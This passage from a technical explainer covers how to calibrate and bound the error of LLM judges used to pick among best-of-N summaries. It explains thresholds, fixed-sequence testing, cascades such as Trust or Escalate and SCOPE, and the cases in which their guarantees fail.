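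For verifiers that give scores, adjusting the cut-off for each generator may help. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on MATH-500, using 19 reward models. With a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When the cut-off was set separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only nine of the 19, about what chance would predict. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether the answers were correct or wrong.

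A verifier that outputs only yes or no has no cut-off to adjust, and neither does a set of tests. Even when a verifier outputs scores, finding the new cut-off requires labels for the new model's output. The comparison also involved only two generators from one family, so a team should measure the false-accept rate again after moving the cut-off.

### Applying this to work without an answer key

Nearly all the best-of-N results above come from maths, science questions and code, where an answer key or a set of tests determines what is correct. The formulas also apply to any work without an answer key or tests, as long as people can label each candidate acceptable or unacceptable, the error rates are measured on the same kind of candidates, and the candidates for each request are independent attempts.

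The percentages are less likely to carry over to summaries, because a model judge may be better or worse at checking a summary against a paper than at checking a proof, and its repeated mistakes may be more or less similar to each other than they are for proofs. The formulas also treat all acceptable summaries as equally good, so they don't show whether the verifier finds the best one.

Small labelled sets also make the estimates less precise. In the running example, the 95% interval for the false-accept rate is 22% to 40%, so the precision ceiling could be anywhere from 64% down to 49%, even if the other rates were known exactly. The estimate is precise enough to show that generating 16 summaries instead of eight would be a waste, but not to choose between two similar verifiers.

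Forecasts for highest-score selection are harder still, because few labelled summaries have top scores. Even for the software fixes, which had an answer key, Iyengar's forecasts for this selection method were off by an average of 3.3 points, twice the error from extending the trend from smaller N. For summaries, labelling the verifier's picks at the N the team plans to use is safer than forecasting, as is labelling a new sample before increasing N.

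## Deciding which scores to act on

A verifier that is too unreliable to judge every summary may still be reliable on some of them. A team can use its labelled set to find which verdicts are safe to act on, and send the rest to a stronger model or a human reader. Researchers call this *selective evaluation*. A verifier *abstains* when it leaves an item undecided, and its *coverage* is the share of items it decides.

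### Setting the threshold

The team first needs a confidence signal, a number that tends to be higher when the verdict is right. It could use the corrected probability that the verdict is right, or the share of repeated critiques that reach the same verdict. The method is still valid with a poor signal, but the verifier can decide fewer items.

The team then decides how often the verifier may disagree with the human readers. For each possible threshold, the team counts the disagreements among the held-out labelled items whose confidence is above that threshold.

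The observed rate is not enough, because it may be low by luck. If the verifier disagreed with the readers on 6 of 120 items, the observed rate is 5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate u at which 6 or fewer disagreements would occur only 5% of the time. For k disagreements in n items, it solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Here u is 9.6%, so the verifier meets a 10% tolerance but not a 5% one. To meet 5% with 120 items, it could disagree with the readers at most once. Even with no disagreements, the team would need at least 59 items to meet 5%.

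Trying many thresholds creates another problem, because one of them may pass by chance. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this. The team tests the strictest threshold first, loosens it one step at a time, and stops at the first failure. The team can end up with a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The team must fix the order of the tests before it looks at the held-out labels.

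Suppose the team labels 400 random summaries from the batch where 30% are acceptable. Its earlier labels showed that the running example's verifier is most reliable at scores near 0.05, followed by 0.40, 0.95 and 0.70. The new labels show the same pattern:

| Scores included | Summaries | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near 0.05 | 158 | 7 | 4.4% | 8.2% |
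| Also near 0.40 | 208 | 12 | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Also near 0.95 | 323 | 46 | 14.2% | 17.8% |
| All | 400 | 96 | 24.0% | 27.8% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the second row passes and the third fails, so the verifier decides 208 of the 400 summaries (52%), all of them rejections. The team can let the verifier discard about half the batch, but a person has to check everything it would accept.

With a tolerance of 5%, the verifier would decide no summaries, even though the observed rate in the first row is 4.4%. Fixed-sequence testing lets the verifier decide more summaries than the usual correction for four tests, which would raise the second row's bound to 10.5% and limit the verifier to the first 158.

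### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this procedure to judges that compare two responses. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled set, their threshold λ satisfies

$$P(\text{verdict matches the human majority} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where α is the tolerated disagreement rate. The researchers set δ to 0.10, so up to one labelled set in ten may produce a threshold that is too loose.

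*Simulated Annotators* estimates a judge's confidence by showing it five examples of one annotator's preferences and asking it to predict that annotator's choice on a new pair. The method repeats this with examples from five annotators and averages the predicted probabilities. The confidence is the average for the preferred response, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the method reduced GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039.

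The judges form a cascade. Mistral 7B, a small model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 is also not confident enough, to GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, fitted on the labelled pairs that the earlier judges left undecided. To keep the overall guarantee, each of the three tests is allowed to fail with probability at most δ/3.

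The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 labelled pairs for setting thresholds. They compared the cascade with GPT-4 Turbo alone, using the loosest threshold whose observed disagreement rate met the target:

| Data and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TL;DR, 90% | Observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| TL;DR, 90% | Cascade with upper bounds | 55.7% | 90.8% |
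| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Cascade with upper bounds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The method that relied on the observed rate missed the target about half the time. The cascade met the target as often as guaranteed, with similar coverage. GPT-4 Turbo made only 17.5% of the cascade's decisions on Chatbot Arena.

But the cascade isn't always cheaper. With five simulated annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4 Turbo once for every pair. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 Turbo and still covered 60.9% of the pairs.

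The judges tended to abstain on pairs that people also found hard. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority response on those pairs, compared with 90% on the others. Sending such a pair to one human reader may therefore produce a label that another reader would dispute.

These judges gave verdicts without writing critiques. Jung and colleagues also had Mistral 7B reason in writing 20 times per pair and averaged the resulting probabilities. This gave a calibration error of 0.29 on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.075 for Simulated Annotators. A team whose verifier writes critiques should compare several confidence signals on its tuning labels.

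### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a signal that takes less compute, with only two runs per pair. The judge compares the responses in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities it gives the same response. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.20 when A comes second, the average is 0.55. This is close to an even split, so the judge abstains. SCOPE measures closeness to an even split as *entropy*, which is highest at 0.5.

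SCOPE also replaces the upper bound with a looser rule. Among the labelled pairs that a threshold would let the judge decide, each wrong verdict adds 1 − α to a total and each right one subtracts α. SCOPE then picks the loosest threshold whose total is −1 or less. With a tolerance α of 5% and 120 decided pairs, this rule allows five wrong verdicts, while the 95% upper bound allows only one.

In return, the guarantee is weaker because it limits the error rate to at most α only on average over possible labelled sets. A particular team's threshold may therefore be too loose. In one test, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, which suggests that many splits exceeded the 10% target.

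Even the average guarantee doesn't hold in general. The proof assumes that a new pair is interchangeable with the labelled ones, but only the labelled ones were used to set the threshold. Suppose 12% of a judge's verdicts are wrong at every level of confidence. With a tolerance of 10%, the rule lets the judge decide some pairs whenever its ten most confident labelled verdicts are all right, which happens 28% of the time. Then 12% of the decided pairs will be wrong, whatever the threshold.

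In practice, the rule worked well when the labelled and new pairs came from the same benchmark. The researchers used 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, half of them for setting the threshold. With a 10% target, average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage depended on the judge and the task:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B: error without abstaining | Qwen2.5 7B: coverage | Llama 3.1 70B: error without abstaining | Llama 3.1 70B: coverage |
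|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 13.4% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

On JudgeBench, whose comparisons are harder, the 7B judge could decide only 2.3% of the pairs.

Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE covered 25% to 54% of MT-Bench, compared with 17% to 23% for Trust or Escalate. The comparison favours SCOPE because they gave Trust or Escalate a cruder signal with only three possible values, instead of the averaged probabilities that Jung and colleagues use. Trust or Escalate also provides a stronger guarantee.

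Using 200 labels gave most of the coverage that 1,000 did. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on MT-Bench, coverage was 36% with 50 labels, 50% with 200 and 55% with 1,000. Wrong labels reduced coverage more than having fewer labels did. Flipping 5% of the labels at random cut the same judge's coverage from 55% to 15%, because the extra disagreements made the judge look less reliable.

For graded scores, conformal methods can give a range that should contain the human rating. A team could then act only when the whole range lies on one side of its cut-off. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined such ranges from three judges. Some methods produced narrow ranges that contained the human rating less than 85% of the time, against a target of 90%, so a team should also check the ranges on held-out labels.

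### A shortlist from many candidates

Confidence is harder to use when best-of-N involves more than two candidates, as it often does. With ten summaries, a judge may divide its probability among several good ones, and a high probability for one of them may no longer mean that people would choose it. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. For Qwen2.5 72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of threshold comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20.

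The researchers first make a shortlist. For each labelled request, they find where the judge ranked the candidate that people preferred. Suppose a team has 99 labelled papers with eight summaries each, and the readers' favourite is among the judge's top three for 90 of them. If a new paper resembles the labelled ones, a shortlist of three will contain the favourite with at least 90% probability.

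The judge then compares only the shortlisted candidates. It picks the top candidate if that candidate's lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set with an upper bound and fixed-sequence testing. Otherwise the judge abstains, and a person could choose from three summaries instead of eight.

If the shortlist misses people's favourite at most 10% of the time, and the judge picks wrongly at most 10% of the time when the favourite is on the shortlist, the final choice should match people's at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This assumes that the shortlist is no more likely to miss the favourite when the judge is confident. The researchers' data support that assumption, but a few polished summaries with invented results could make it false by pushing the favourite off the shortlist and giving the judge a clear winner.

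With ten candidates, the strongest judge, GPT-OSS 120B, agreed with the human preference 54% to 60% of the time when it chose on every request. With the shortlist, it decided 64% to 72% of requests and met the 81% target in at least 95% of splits. Without the shortlist, using the same confidence measure, it decided 50% to 58% of requests and met the target in only 72% to 79% of splits.

The second result is puzzling because fixed-sequence testing remains valid even when higher confidence doesn't mean higher agreement. Poorly ordered confidence scores should reduce coverage but not cause so many missed targets. The baseline may have differed from the published procedure. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much the shortlist improves reliability.

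The candidates also differed from those in ordinary best-of-N. The original datasets contained only pairs, so Li and colleagues pooled responses to the same request and had other models write more, in the style of a response that people had not preferred, to make sets of ten. They treated the response that people had preferred most often in the original pairs as the best of the ten, although nobody had compared all ten. Eight summaries from one strong model would probably be harder to tell apart than these responses.

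### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a program searches the web for the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge then decides again, and abstains if its uncertainty exceeds a second threshold.

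With a tolerated error rate of 20%, web search raised one judge's coverage of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 7% to 82%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same judge could decide only 2% of the questions, even with web results. Search also made judges less certain on 14% to 29% of items, so the second threshold is necessary.

The guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the main results come from searching many pairs on the labelled set and keeping the one with the highest coverage. This search makes it more likely that the chosen pair did well by chance. The researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

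Web results change, so the researchers repeated the searches for two of their datasets about three months later. Fewer than half the pages were the same, but the old thresholds still kept the error rate below each target. For paper summaries, a team could apply the same idea by having the verifier read the summary and abstract first, and the full paper only when the verifier is uncertain.

### Where expert labels help most

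Another expert label helps more when the verifier can't predict what experts would say than when careful experts disagree about a summary, because one more label won't settle their disagreement. The items on which the verifier is least certain are therefore not always the best ones to send to experts.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates these two sources of uncertainty. A judge predicts the share q of experts who would choose a label, and a statistical model estimates how many expert labels that prediction is worth, λ. If c of the n experts asked so far chose the label, the updated estimate is

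$$\frac{\lambda q + c}{\lambda + n}$$

Suppose the judge predicts that half of experts would accept each of two summaries, and each prediction counts as much as five expert labels. Nobody has labelled summary A, while five of ten experts have accepted summary B. The estimate is 50% for both, but one more acceptance would move A's estimate to 58% and B's only to 53%. The next label should therefore go to A, even though the two summaries would tie in a ranking by total uncertainty.

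Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and revealed between zero and ten of the labels for each pair. When experts could review 10% of the pairs, choosing them by the judge's lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did almost as well, because the model gave the judge's predictions nearly the same weight on every pair. A team can therefore start with this simpler rule. The method may do better when a verifier's knowledge varies widely between fields, but this test couldn't show that.

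The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide. In a separate test, the judge had to predict the results of 100 rolls of loaded dice from a description of each die. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no useful information, and 15 when it was detailed enough for an almost perfect prediction.

### When the guarantees fail

These guarantees all assume that new items resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on responses from some models and applying them to responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. This is reassuring, but all the responses came from Chatbot Arena.

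SCOPE's error guarantee failed under larger changes. When Badshah and colleagues set its thresholds on RewardBench and applied them to MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 15% to 20% instead of the promised 10%. RewardBench is easier, so the thresholds were too loose for the other two. Thresholds can also be too loose for a new summarising model if its mistakes are harder to spot.

Keeping only the top-scoring candidates also changes the mix of summaries, even if the summarising model stays the same. With a tolerance of 20%, the verifier in the running example could decide 323 of the 400 labelled summaries, since the upper bound in the third row is 17.8%. But readers rejected 34 of the 115 summaries that scored near 0.95, or 30%. If the team generates eight summaries of each paper and keeps the highest-scoring one, nearly all of its picks will score in this range. The overall error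 rate was low because the verifier's rejections were reliable, and best-of-N leaves those rejected summaries out. To get a guarantee that covers its picks, the team has to set the threshold using only labelled picks.

The guarantees also concern agreement with the labellers rather than correctness. If the verifier disagrees with the labellers on 10% of the summaries it decides, and the labellers are wrong about 6% of them, the verifier could be wrong about as many as 16%.

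A team can detect some of these failures by having readers label a random sample of the decisions the verifier makes once it is in use. If the true disagreement rate were still 10%, a sample of 100 would contain 16 or more disagreements only about 4% of the time. A result that high is a good reason to have people make all the decisions again until the team sets a new threshold.
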